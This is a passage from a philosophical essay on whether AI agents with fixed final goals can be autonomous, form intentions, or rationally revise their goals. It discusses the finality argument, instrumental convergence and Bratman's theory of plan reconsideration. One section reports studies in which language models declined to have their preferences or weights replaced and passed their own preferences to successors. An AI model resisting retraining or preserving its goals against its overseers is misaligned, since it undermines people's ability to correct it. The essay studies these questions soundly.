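All this assumes that people can reason about final goals. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends and not about the ends themselves, just as a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) defines the doctrine as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. Garver, in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Henry Richardson's 1994 book of that title, adds that on this view the choice of means is rational but amoral. If the strictest version of instrumentalism is true, people's final goals can change only through such things as illness, habit or falling in love, and not through reasoning. Everyone would then share the robot's inability to reason its way to a new goal.

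Richardson rejects the view, as did the philosopher Aurel Kolnai in his essay "Deliberation Is of Ends". One reason to agree with them is that most ends are vague. A man who wants a good retirement can't look for means to it until he has worked out what a good retirement would be. If he decides to live by the sea, that is part of his good retirement, not a means to it. Some scholars think Aristotle's phrase "what contributes to the end" covers parts as well as means, in which case he allowed for this kind of deliberation.

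In *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson argues that making an end more definite, which he calls *specification*, need not be arbitrary, because one should specify an end in the way that best fits all one's other ends. If a man planning his retirement also wants to see his grandchildren grow up, he has a reason to retire to their town instead of the sea. Richardson applies the same method to ultimate ends.

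An instrumentalist can reply that the man is only looking for the best way to satisfy two desires he already had. That is plausible in the retirement case, but less so where thinking about an end changes it. Taylor (1976), in *Responsibility for Self*, describes a man who struggles to stop overeating and sees this as a matter of dignity. Someone persuades him that it is instead about his health and his chances of enjoying other things. He still aims to give up cream cake, but Taylor argues that his desire is now a different one, because it no longer involves shame or the shame has turned into something else. If Taylor is right, people can change their ends by thinking about how to describe them.

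### A fixed goal that leaves much open

The computer scientist Louise Dennis agrees that an agent limited to maximising paper clips would have very little autonomy, but she doubts that this is true of every agent with a fixed goal. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a commentary on Totschnig's paper, she imagines an agent whose fixed goal is to serve humanity. It makes as many paper clips as it can until it judges that the world has enough, then starts to maximise something else that people need. Dennis thinks that many people would call this agent fully autonomous, and that it isn't clear they would be wrong.

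A richer set of goals doesn't necessarily give an agent more autonomy, though engineers sometimes claim that it does, as in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). A servant with forty duties may have no more say over them than a servant with four. Dennis's agent has more say than either servant because it judges for itself when a task has stopped being worth doing.

Aristotle thought that everyone has the same ultimate end, living well, and that nobody chooses to have it. People still disagree about what living well consists in, and often change their minds. If they can direct their own lives under such an end, then having a fixed final goal doesn't rule out full autonomy. An agent's autonomy also depends on how much its goal leaves open. The goal "Deliver parcels in this building" settles nearly everything important about what a robot will do. An agent with the goal "Serve humanity"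 could choose between making paper clips and curing diseases, though it couldn't take up astronomy purely for its own sake.

Totschnig holds that agents could change their goals in the light of higher values, which might come from the objective world, reason itself, the agent's evolution or its subjective will. Dennis also points out that, on this account, the agent couldn't change some of these values once it had them. So even an agent that Totschnig calls fully autonomous could have fixed highest values. It would differ from Dennis's agent only in having found those values for itself, and Dennis isn't sure whether Totschnig thinks this is essential. If he does, full autonomy depends on where an agent's highest values came from and no longer on whether it can change them.

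Autonomy may also come in degrees. Wheeler's *Autonomy* discusses an account by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, which measures autonomy by three features of the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour: how far the agent's own experience has shaped them, how far they arise within the agent instead of following an outside design, and how far the agent can reflect on them and modify them. The robot that learned by trial and error to call the lift does fairly well on the first but lacks the third. Wheeler thinks full autonomy also requires agents to arrive at their own life-plan and adapt it to experience. Dennis's agent constantly adapts its plans, but someone else chose the goal they serve.

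### The regress of values

Engineers might try to free Dennis's agent from its fixed goal by giving it a higher value, such as the growth of knowledge, by which it could judge whether serving humanity was still worthwhile. But that higher value would then be fixed, and adding another above it would raise the same problem. The series might end with a value that the agent can't revise or one that changes for no reason, or it might go on forever, which no finite machine could manage. If full autonomy required agents to choose each of their values by a higher one, no human being would have it either.

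The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre thought that people choose their basic values without any reason. His best-known example is a young man who must either stay with his ailing mother or leave to join the French Resistance. Taylor replies that this is a dilemma only because both duties already have force for him. If they got that force from his choice, he could escape the dilemma by declaring one of them void. Similarly, a robot that picked its highest value at random would have a new value but no more control over itself than before.

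A better solution is to have no highest value. Watson argues that people can disown some of their ends only from the standpoint of others that they keep, so they can't disown all of them at once. Taylor describes a kind of re-evaluation in which every value is open to revision, although there is no higher language in which to judge between them. People have to start from the terms they have and be ready for those terms to change. He compares this to philosophy, where people often start with a badly formed question and end up answering a different one.

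A machine could do a crude version of this. Suppose the robot values speed, quiet corridors and the trust of the staff, and gives up any value that conflicts with both of the others. It finds that racing round corners is noisy and makes people distrust it, so it gives up speed. It then starts to value careful handling, which is quiet and wins people's trust. But people keep walking into the silent robot, which damages the parcels and makes the staff wary, so it gives up quiet too. In time, it might have none of its original values left, although it had a reason for every change and no single value ever determined the changes.

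Someone who thinks there must always be a fixed point could say that it is now the two-against-one rule, which the engineers wrote. But the robot doesn't pursue that rule as a goal, and robots with different starting values would end up with different values by following it. People presumably also have ways of reasoning that they never chose. Dennis mentions another possibility, that systems that combine several considerations are really approximating one very complicated utility function. Perhaps some function would fit everything the robot might come to value, whatever its history. But a function that flexible would fit a human life equally well, so it wouldn't show that the robot's goal is more fixed than a person's.

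A serious drawback of such a system is that nothing guarantees its changes are improvements. A long series of reasonable steps could lead it to values it would have rejected at the start. A company that wants its parcels delivered has good reason to prefer Dennis's design.

### Whether intention requires it too

Even if an agent needs changeable final goals to be fully autonomous, it may not need them to form intentions. A clerk who files letters on instructions can still intend to file them. Similarly, Watson suggests that addictions, manias and phobias can lead people to act intentionally but not freely. Autonomy and intention are easy to confuse because saying "the robot is only carrying out its makers' choice" seems to deny the robot both.

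Animals are a test case for this view. Frankfurt classifies all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons, yet he accepts that some appear to deliberate and to make decisions based on earlier thought. A cat that has heard a mouse behind a skirting board may wait there for an hour and leave only when the mouse has gone. The cat can't ask whether mice are worth catching, but whether it intends to catch this one depends on how it waits, for instance whether it resists distractions and looks for a better position.

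Some people will deny that the cat intends anything. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, count cats as agents, because it is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch or pushes a glass off the table. But they object to defining agency by intent, where intent requires beliefs and desires, because that would exclude most animals. Anyone who denies the cat intentions for this reason does so because of a claim about its beliefs and desires, not because it can't change its final goals.

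A three-year-old who has made a drawing for her grandmother is a harder case for this view. She puts it by the front door, won't let her brother have it and cries if her parents leave it behind. She is surely settled on giving it to her grandmother, although she has no view on whether affection or a love of praise ought to move her. She will probably be able to think about that when she is older, but she already intends to give the drawing.

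The clearest counterexample is an adult with one unshakeable aim. Since boyhood, a man has wanted above all to look after his disabled sister. He decides to catch the 5:10 train so that he can cook her supper, turns down a drink with his colleagues and buys rice on the way to the station. If intending required the ability to change one's final goal, he might not intend to catch the train, which is absurd. A defender of the requirement could say that he is able to give up his aim but never will. But if an illness had taken away this ability a year ago without his noticing, he would still have made the same plans in the same way. He might well be less free than before, but it is hard to believe that he hasn't intended to catch a train since.

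A better argument for the requirement is that a final goal that was never in question can't have been settled, so it may not be something the agent intends. The robot's makers, not the robot, settled that it would make deliveries. But its goal leaves open whether to deliver the parcel or the inhaler first, and the robot can settle that. A robot whose goal determined every turn of its wheels would have nothing left to settle on the way, even if it could replace the goal.

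## Whether a rational agent would ever change its final goal

Even if the engineers give the delivery robot the power to replace its final goal, the robot may never use it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that a rational agent would keep the final goal it started with. Totschnig calls their reasoning the *finality argument*, and he wrote his defence of fully autonomous AI mainly to refute it.

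### The argument in numbers

The finality argument has five steps:

1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal. Without one, it would have no grounds for doing one thing rather than another.
2. It judges every action open to it by how well the action serves the final goal it has now.
3. Changing its final goal is one of these actions.
4. If it changed its goal, it would stop working towards the old one, which would then be less likely to come about.
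5. By the agent's present goal, the change is therefore worse than no change, so a rational agent won't make it.

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that values only paper clips. Suppose it expects to make 100 paper clips if it keeps its goal. It also expects that if it switched to valuing staples, it would make 500 staples but only the 20 paper clips already on the production line.

| | Paper clips expected | Staples expected |
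|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps its goal | 100 | 0 |
| Agent switches to staples | 20 | 500 |

The agent compares its options only by how many paper clips each would produce, so it prefers keeping its goal, which yields 100, to switching, which yields 20. Switching would also produce 500 staples, but the agent would value them only after the switch, so they don't affect its decision.

People who accept the argument draw both a fear and a hope from it. Bostrom fears that a self-improving AI with the goal of making paper clips would never question that goal and would turn the whole universe into paper clips. The hope is that an AI with the goal of serving humanity would keep its goal just as firmly, however powerful it became.

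Even an agent that calculates in exactly this way should sometimes change its final goal. Suppose the owners will scrap the paper clip maker tonight unless it takes up staples. Keeping its goal now yields no paper clips and switching yields 20, so it should switch for the sake of paper clips. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing either button makes it want only to press the other one. If the agent avoids every change of goal, it can never press the left button. If it lets its goal change with each press, it gets five left presses out of ten. Step 4 is therefore usually true, but an agent that can calculate will find the exceptions.

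### Changing a goal by mistake

At most, the argument shows that an agent will avoid changes it can foresee. Dennis points out that no agent has a perfect model of the world, since such a model would have to be as complex as the world itself. The paper clip maker might install an update to cut wire faster without foreseeing that the update also rewrites its scoring. It would have picked the action that looked best for paper clips and ended up wanting staples. This is more like the unplanned drift that can happen during long tasks than goal revision in the strict sense, because the agent didn't reason its way to staples.

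Dennis also doubts that real systems will always look for the best action. That can take too long, so a system may settle for an action that is good enough. Suppose the paper clip maker accepts the first plan it finds that yields at least 15 paper clips, and switching to staples yields 20. If that is the first plan it examines, it will change its final goal deliberately and with full knowledge of the consequences.

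Some goals can also be completed. Dennis notes that in several branches of AI, a goal is a state of affairs that the agent either has or hasn't brought about, such as there being enough paper clips. Once there are enough and they are safe, the agent loses nothing by adopting a new goal, such as making staples.

### Whether a goal can stay the same while the agent learns

Totschnig begins with two objections to the finality argument that he doesn't think are decisive. The first is that people sometimes change their final goals, as when a political campaigner gives up her cause and devotes herself to her family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution and society have left human minds muddled, so she never had a single final goal to change. The second is that it seems unintelligent to keep making paper clips forever. Defenders reply that a machine needn't share our sense of what is absurd,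 and that it may treat what we call obstinacy as consistency. Totschnig accepts that both replies have some force.

His main objection is that the finality argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its picture of the world. He borrows a question that the philosopher Steve Petersen asked in 2017 about Bostrom's example. Does an object still count as a paper clip when the agent has used up all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, to make such objects? The agent should carry on if it does, but otherwise should stop long before that point, because it would only be producing bent wire. The agent's answer depends on what it comes to believe about things like how words get their meaning.

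Petersen thought that engineers might avoid the problem by specifying the alloy, shape and size of the objects without mentioning what they are for. Totschnig doubts that any wording is safe, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. Physicists define the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in a tiny fraction of a second, and they could be wrong about light. Early chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If someone ordered us to collect it, we wouldn't know whether to give up or to look for whatever the chemists would have wanted if they had known better.

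This is right in principle, but it seems unlikely to matter much for bent wire, because a better theory of light would probably leave nearly every object within tolerance. The point is much stronger for a goal like serving humanity. Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree that nobody can specify that goal exactly and that the agent would have to learn what it means.

The defenders reply that clarifying a goal is not replacing it. An agent that decides useless wire doesn't count as a paper clip still wants to make paper clips. Bostrom describes an advanced AI whose final value stays essentially the same while the AI comes to understand it better. Totschnig answers that the goal then stays the same only in name. Nobody can predict how such an agent will interpret its instructions, so for practical purposes it determines its own goal.

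One way to tell whether an agent has clarified its goal or replaced it is to ask whether it would have accepted the new interpretation at the start, had it known what it knows now. A man who has promised to bring his sister her usual tablets clarifies his goal if he finds that the brand no longer exists and buys the same drug under another name. He replaces it if he decides on the way that flowers are the best medicine.

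But sometimes the original goal doesn't settle the matter. The paper clip maker's early scoring may not determine how to count wire in a world without paper. Its present goal then favours neither interpretation, so the agent can't make the comparison in step 5 of the finality argument. It has to decide for itself what it is aiming at, like the man planning his retirement. The finality argument therefore allows an agent to shape its final goal only where that goal is vague.

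Totschnig has a further argument that he considers incontrovertible. An AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that anyone has reason to pursue a goal only if some value supports it. So it would pursue only goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognized, even if we gave it others.

Totschnig's argument is weak where it moves from knowing this to acting on it. An anthropologist can understand a taboo without feeling bound by it. Parents who learn that they love their children because such love helped their ancestors spread their genes don't stop loving them, even if they see no value in spreading genes. If the paper clip maker's choices depend only on how many paper clips it expects, believing that paper clips are worthless won't change its choices, because that belief doesn't change the expected number. His argument requires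 an agent whose choices respond to its judgements of value. Human choices often do, but he doesn't show that any agent intelligent enough to make such judgements must act on them.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue against the finality argument without making claims about values. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Defenders of the finality argument rely only on means-rationality, which roughly matches the definition of instrumental rationality in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013).

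Suppose that on Monday the paper clip maker makes every paper clip it can. In the evening it presses a button that will make it value only staples, and on Tuesday it makes as many staples as it can. It makes no paper clips on Tuesday, but by then it no longer wants any. According to Southan and colleagues, an agent that drops a goal in this way never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. They claim only that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They don't predict that agents will drop their goals, and they can accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

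An obvious reply is that the agent still has the goal of making paper clips when it presses the button on Monday evening. It knows that pressing the button will reduce the number of paper clips from 100 to 20, so it is choosing a worse means to a goal it has at that moment. If it had instead thrown away Tuesday's supply of wire, with the same result, people would call that irrational, even though the shortage wouldn't begin until Tuesday.

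Southan and colleagues answer that the two cases differ because an agent that throws away its wire will still want paper clips when it runs short, whereas an agent that presses the button won't. In their view, means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal that it will no longer have when it fails.

Whether this difference matters depends on what the agent wants. A woman who wants to go dancing on Saturday may want to go only if she still feels like it then. If the wish passes by Friday, she has lost nothing, and she had no reason on Monday to protect it. The man who wants above all to look after his disabled sister cares about what happens to her, whether or not he goes on having that wish. He wouldn't take a pill that made him stop caring about her, because she would still need her supper.

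The same difference appears in the formulas that an agent might maximise. Let *s*<sub>*t*</sub> be the state of the world at time *t*, *U*<sub>0</sub> the agent's present way of scoring states, and *U*<sub>*t*</sub> the way it will score them at time *t*. Two possible sums are:

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *U*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)  and  Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *U*<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

An agent that maximises the first sum judges the whole future by its present goal, so it compares 100 with 20 and doesn't press the button. An agent that maximises the second sum judges each moment by the goal it will have then, so it counts Tuesday's 500 staples at full value and presses the button. It would do even better by adopting a goal that the world already satisfies, such as wanting there to be air. An agent that counts only the next hour would lose nothing from a goal change that took effect later.

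So the timing problem refutes the claim that every agent with a goal must protect it. It doesn't affect agents of the first kind, which are the ones Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom have in mind. If someone builds a program that maximises the first sum and can predict what the button does, it won't press the button, whether or not philosophers would call pressing it irrational. Defenders of the claim can also say that an agent of the second kind never had paper clips as its final goal. Its final goal was to succeed at whatever it happened to want, and it keeps that goal through every switch.

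The same reasoning would have odd results for intentions. It would let the delivery robot escape all criticism for dropping its three o'clock job at noon, because at three it would no longer intend to do it. Accepting the job would then not settle what the robot will do at three. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, a robot that drops jobs this freely isn't committed to them.

### How strongly random desires favour staying the same

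The finality argument is part of a larger claim, *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as surviving, gathering resources and keeping their final goals unchanged. Gallow tests this claim by assuming that we know nothing about what a highly intelligent agent wants. He treats its desires as a random draw from all possible desires and uses decision theory to work out which choices would then be more likely.

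In his simplest example, the agent first decides whether to keep its desires or change them, and then chooses between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If it changes its desires, it will certainly choose *a*. If it keeps them, it will choose whichever prize it now prefers. There are three outcomes to compare:

- it keeps its desires and gets *a*, with value *D*(keep, *a*)
- it keeps its desires and gets *b*, with value *D*(keep, *b*)
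- it changes its desires and gets *a*, with value *D*(change, *a*)

The agent keeps its desires if either of the first two values is greater than the third. Gallow concludes only that the chance of this is "more than 50%". If the three values are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three. With ten prizes instead of two, the same reasoning gives ten out of eleven. The agent tends to keep its desires because they will then guide a later choice, and that guidance matters more when there are more options.

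A two-to-one bias still leaves a third of cases in which the agent changes its desires, because it happens to like the outcome in which it has changed them. Such a liking would be strange in a delivery robot. Gallow also considers an agent that cares only about which prize it gets. Half the time it prefers *b* and wants to keep its desires, and the other half it prefers *a* and is indifferent to changing them. Since it never prefers to change, the finality argument is nearly right in this example about agents that care only about results.

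Gallow expects the bias to appear in many other decisions, but he doesn't estimate how many, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face. He also stresses that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire. In the same way, suppose the paper clip maker could guard against tampering by making five fewer paper clips, and a change of goal would mean 80 fewer. The safeguard is then worth having only if the risk of a change is above 5/80, or 6.25 percent. If the risk is lower, a perfectly rational agent will leave its goal unguarded.

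Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival or gathering resources, and he thinks the biases he does find are at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, likewise argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence is strong enough to show that AI systems will try to disempower humanity.

Engineers don't have to draw an agent's desires at random, and they may be able to design goals that an agent has no reason to protect. *Corrigibility Transformation* also deals with the opposite danger, that an agent might have a reason to bring about a change in its own goal. Its test scores both options by the agent's present goal and caps the value of switching to a new goal at the value of keeping the old one. If the cap changes which actions are best, the present goal gives the agent an incentive to tamper with it.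 For the ordinary paper clip maker, switching is worth 20 and keeping is worth 100, so the cap makes no difference. For the one whose owners threaten to scrap it, keeping is worth 0, so the cap lowers the value of switching from 20 to 0. Switching is then no longer the better choice, which shows that the agent had an incentive to tamper.

### How language models respond to the prospect of new values

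In 2020, Totschnig thought that existing machines offered little evidence about whether a rational agent would change its final goal, because a self-driving car, for example, learns only about road traffic. Language models can discuss where values come from and how companies train models to have them, so researchers can at least ask them about changes to their own values.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much AI models valued different outcomes by giving them many forced choices between pairs, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. The researchers then added outcomes in which a model's own preference would reverse in the future. For example, a model that now ranked the fall in poverty above the kayak would come to rank the kayak higher. They measured how the value a model gave to a reversal varied with the strength of the preference being reversed. Larger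 models tended to be more averse to having their strong preferences reversed.

That is roughly what the finality argument predicts, but there are other explanations. A model might give a low rating to a future in which an AI prefers kayaks to less poverty simply because that is a bad preference for any AI to have. *Utility Engineering* also makes clear that these answers don't show that models actively resist changes to their values. In other tests, though, language models have sometimes acted in ways that would protect their values from retraining.

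In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five openly available models to approve or decline an operator's proposal to replace their objective, or their preferences, with different ones that would meet the team's requirements equally well. The models mostly declined new preferences but were more divided about a new objective. Hao and Ho then trained copies of the models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, without mentioning wanting or valuing anything. Copies that learned to identify with their weights became more likely to refuse a replacement of those weights. The training's effect on answers about objectives and preferences is unclear, because the paper's averages for those answers don't match its results for each model.

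An agent can also preserve its goals by passing them on. In another scenario, a model was about to retire with no backup and had to configure its successor. Without the special training, the models gave the successor their own current preferences in 98 percent of the answers that picked an option. Hao and Ho also asked three of the models to configure the successor of an unrelated system. The trained copies answered almost as they did for their own successors, and one of the untrained models usually kept the other system's preferences too. These results suggest a habit of leaving things as they are when nobody has given a reason for a change, which a model could have without being attached to its own goals. All these choices were also hypothetical, and no model could change its own weights.

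Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. This gave the models real control, but over something smaller than a final goal. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In some runs the task instructions told the model to make itself better or happier, and in others they set no goal.

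The models differed greatly in when they stopped. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11 percent of its runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rounds. But honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred among the values that all six models wrote into their prompts, and these values remained stable even in the longest run, although the wording changed.

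These models could have written almost any values into their prompts, and they kept returning to the same few. But Stroganov measured what the prompts said, not how the models behaved. Each model's weights also stayed the same while it rewrote its prompt. If a model's values are mainly in its weights, it could rewrite its prompt repeatedly without putting those values at risk. A harder test would be to let a model choose the data for its own retraining and see whether it ever chose data it expected to change its values.

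## How much revision a commitment can survive

An agent can intend to do something while knowing that it could change its mind, as long as it doesn't expect to. A man who intends to catch the 5:10 train knows that he could still go for a drink with his colleagues, but he is settled on the train. A delivery robot can be in the same position. Suppose it accepts a job at nine in the morning for three in the afternoon, knowing that its software can reopen the decision at any moment before then. The robot can still be settled on the job at nine if it doesn't expect to change its mind. A puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983 shows what happens when an agent does expect to change its mind.

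### A plan one expects to drop

A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her sick but wouldn't kill her. If she has the intention at midnight, she will receive the money in the morning and can keep it even if she never drinks the toxin. By the afternoon she will either have the million or not, so drinking would only make her sick. She knows tonight that she will reason this way tomorrow, so she expects not to drink. If Mele is right that nobody can intend to do what they are convinced they will not do, she can't form the intention, even if she wants to.

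The money gives her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. She might solve this problem by making herself forget the terms of the offer. Bratman discusses a version by the philosopher Edward McClennen that rules this out. A machine scans her at midnight and approves the payment only if she intends to drink and won't abandon the plan the next day.

A robot could face the same problem. Suppose the engineers will fit a better battery at noon if the robot is by then settled on driving up and down an empty corridor at three. The drive would serve no purpose and wear down its tyres. The robot can easily write "empty corridor, 15:00" in its plan store. But if its software reopens any plan that has stopped serving a purpose, the robot can predict at noon that the entry won't make it drive at three, so the entry is not an intention.

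An agent that can revise its plans can still be settled on one, unless it firmly expects to drop that plan. A robot that expects to drop one job in a hundred can still be settled on each job as it comes, but it can't be settled on any job if it expects to drop every one before starting.

### Habits of reconsideration and resolute choice

Davidson compared an intention about the future to an interim report, which an agent has no general reason to act on if its view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison ignores the drawbacks of reconsidering. Reconsidering takes time, and an agent has usually arranged other plans around the original one by the time it reconsiders.

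An agent can't rationally intend what it believes to be impossible, so if the robot learns that it can't get upstairs, it has to reconsider its plan. Other news only confirms the plan, such as a message that the recipient is especially keen to have her parcel. The difficult cases are in between, as in Bratman's example of someone who arrives at a theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than he thought, or that a string quartet is playing nearby.

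Whether the robot should stop and think depends on how much it would gain. If comparing two jobs takes 20 seconds and the better job would save only 5, it should carry on, even though it would have changed its mind if it had compared them. If the better job would save two minutes, it should stop. But the robot usually can't tell how much time it would save without making the comparison. People have the same problem, and according to Bratman they mostly rely on habits that make them reconsider only in some circumstances. He counts a habit as reasonable if it does well enough, over the long run, at getting the agent what it rationally wants. Part of the benefit is that other people are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who usually turns up. If the habit is reasonable, it is also reasonable to keep an intention that the habit didn't prompt the agent to reconsider.

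Bratman's theory of when to reconsider an intention resembles rule utilitarianism, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart attacked. Rule utilitarians justify rules by their good consequences and then judge acts by the rules. Suppose someone has made a promise to a dying man on a desert island, and breaking it would clearly do more good than keeping it. Smart called it superstitious "rule-worship" to keep the promise just because keeping promises does good in general. To avoid a similar worship of habits, Bratman says that an agent should reconsider, whatever her habits, if it is obvious to her that reconsidering would be worthwhile and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement.

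The outcome of the toxin case depends on this limit. In the afternoon, drinking is obviously pointless, so on Bratman's view a reasonable person reconsiders and doesn't drink. She therefore can't get the money. McClennen thinks she should be a *resolute chooser*, who forms the plan and sticks to it because people who follow such a policy do better. He compares the woman at midnight and the woman the next afternoon to two people who need to coordinate. If the second will do her part, they end up with a million dollars and an illness, which both prefer to having neither. Bratman agrees that coordination matters but holds that once she starts deliberating in the afternoon, she should consider only what she can still affect.

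McClennen's policy plainly gives better results if one can follow it. The dispute is over whether a rational person can, since when it is time to drink she has to ignore an overwhelming argument against drinking. Bratman conjectured in 1992 that this matters less for machines. An engineer only has to find out which policy works best in the long run and build it in. Smart's objection doesn't arise for her, because the robot is the one that must carry out the pointless act. If she prevents the robot from reopening its three o'clock entry, it will get its battery at noon and wear down its tyres at three.

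In a joint reply, McClennen denied having argued for following a policy without limit. He held that his view of planning also reduces the problem of rule-worship and that nothing in Bratman's account of plans rules it out. He also held that his view gives no reason to hold people and machines to different standards.

Bratman's conjecture seems right for a robot that never asks why it has its rules. But a system that can revise its final goals through its own reasoning can presumably ask this too. At three o'clock it would find that the reason for sticking to plans doesn't apply to this trip. It would then face the woman's problem, unless the engineers had prevented it from revising that one rule.

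### Rules for reopening a plan

To give a robot reasonable habits of reconsideration, engineers have to write them as rules. In the IRMA design these rules belong in the filter override, but Bratman and his co-authors did not specify them. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) tested one such rule on a simulated grid, where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Obstacles block some squares, new holes keep appearing, and a hole needs one tile for each square it covers. The task is a simplified version of a robot carrying messages around an office.

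Cariani gives the formula that the agent can use when it deliberates. The *likely value* of a hole *h* that needs *n* tiles is

LV(*h*) = score(*h*) / (dist(*a*, *h*) + Σ<sub>*i*=1…*n*</sub> 2 · dist(*h*, *t*<sub>*i*</sub>))

Here dist(*a*, *h*) is the distance from the agent to the hole, and dist(*h*, *t*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the distance from the hole to each tile. The 2 is presumably there because the agent has to walk out to the tile and then push it back. The override is much simpler. It lets the agent consider a new hole only if

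(points for the new hole − points for the current hole) > *v*

where *v* is a threshold that the designer sets. Suppose an agent is on its way to one hole when two others appear, each needing a single tile:

| Hole | Points | Agent to hole | Hole to tile | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 / (4 + 2) = 1 |
| East | 9 | 8 | 5 | 9 / (8 + 10) = 0.5 |
| West | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 / (1 + 2) ≈ 1.67 |

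If *v* is 2, the eastern hole passes because it is worth 3 points more than the current one. The agent stops to deliberate, finds that the hole is too far away and carries on, having wasted time. The western hole is worth 1 point less than the current one, so the override blocks it, although deliberation would have chosen it. Lowering *v* to −2 would let both holes through, and the agent would find the better hole but deliberate much more often.

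David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler version of Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered at every step, after a fixed number of steps, or only after filling the hole they were aiming for. Agents that waited until they had filled the hole did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, while those that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast. How often the delivery robot should reconsider therefore depends on how fast its surroundings change, and a rule that suits a quiet office at night might make it reconsider far too rarely in a hospital at noon.

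### Cariani's proposal

Cariani objects to clock-based rules because he thinks an agent should reconsider in response to changes in its surroundings or its own attitudes, and the passing of time is at best a rough sign of those changes. He thinks Pollack and Ringuette's rule is closer to what is needed but too tied to one task. Suppose an agent needs only 3 more points to reach its target and is walking to a distant hole worth 10. A 3-point hole that opens beside it would let it reach the target at once, but the rule ignores that hole if the threshold is positive.

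An obvious repair is to compare how desirable the two options are overall. This creates a small problem with units, since "5 points more desirable", like "5 degrees warmer", has no definite meaning without a scale. Cariani thinks setting the threshold relative to a scale can fix that. The serious problem is that deliberation consists mostly of working out how desirable each option is overall, so the agent would have to deliberate in order to decide whether to deliberate.

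Martijn Schut and colleagues treated the choice of whether to reconsider a plan as reasoning about reasoning. In one of their models, the agent divides its average distance from all the squares on the board by its estimate of how many new holes have appeared since it last deliberated. It keeps its plan if the result is greater than its distance from its target hole. With an average distance of 8 and two new holes, the result is 4, so an agent 3 steps from its hole keeps its plan. With four new holes, the result is 2, so it reconsiders. Cariani points out that this rule ignores what the new holes are worth and how near they are. He also doubts that it is reasoning about reasoning in any interesting sense, because the agent only quickly checks its environment.

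He concludes that a quick check is what an agent needs, provided it is a check on the right things. His own rule uses what he calls *known determinants* of desirability, the factors behind the agent's preferences that it can assess at almost no cost. An option *o* reopens deliberation if there is some known determinant *d*<sub>*i*</sub> for which

*d*<sub>*i*</sub>(*o*) − *d*<sub>*i*</sub>(current) > τ<sub>*i*</sub>

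Each factor has its own threshold τ<sub>*i*</sub>, and the agent compares only options that answer the same question, such as which job to do next. Suppose the robot rates urgency from 0 to 10 and has an urgency threshold of 5. If it plans to deliver a parcel rated 2, it will reconsider for an inhaler rated 9, because the difference of 7 exceeds the threshold, but not for a stapler rated 3, where the difference is 1.

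Cariani's rule takes little computation and doesn't depend on the task, but it can miss a good option whose advantages are spread out. A new job might be 4 points more urgent than the parcel, and also nearer and easier, but the robot would never consider it if no single advantage crossed its threshold. The rule can also make the opposite error and reopen the plan for a job that is excellent in one respect and hopeless in every other. Any check that takes less computation than deliberation will make some errors, and only simulations could show whether this rule makes fewer than its rivals. Cariani says such comparisons are urgent, but he hasn't run them.

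Designers of language model agents are now returning to these questions. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review, finds that agents that revise their plans after reflecting on their progress still lack a lasting record of their intentions and explicit rules for continuing, suspending or abandoning them. *Proactive AI* (2026) proposes such a record for chat assistants. It stores the messages an assistant plans to send later and when to reconsider them. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) proposes a threshold theory of commitment to plans. An agent that changes its mind also has to adjust its other plans, as a traveller who gives up a trip has to cancel the hotel. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) approaches this task through the logic of how beliefs should change.

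### From plans to final goals

All these rules need a standard that stays the same while the plan changes. The Tileworld agent switches from filling one hole to filling another in order to score points, which is its goal both before and after the switch. Bratman judges a habit by how well it satisfies the agent's rational desires over the long run, and when he discusses new information, he assumes the agent's basic desires haven't changed.

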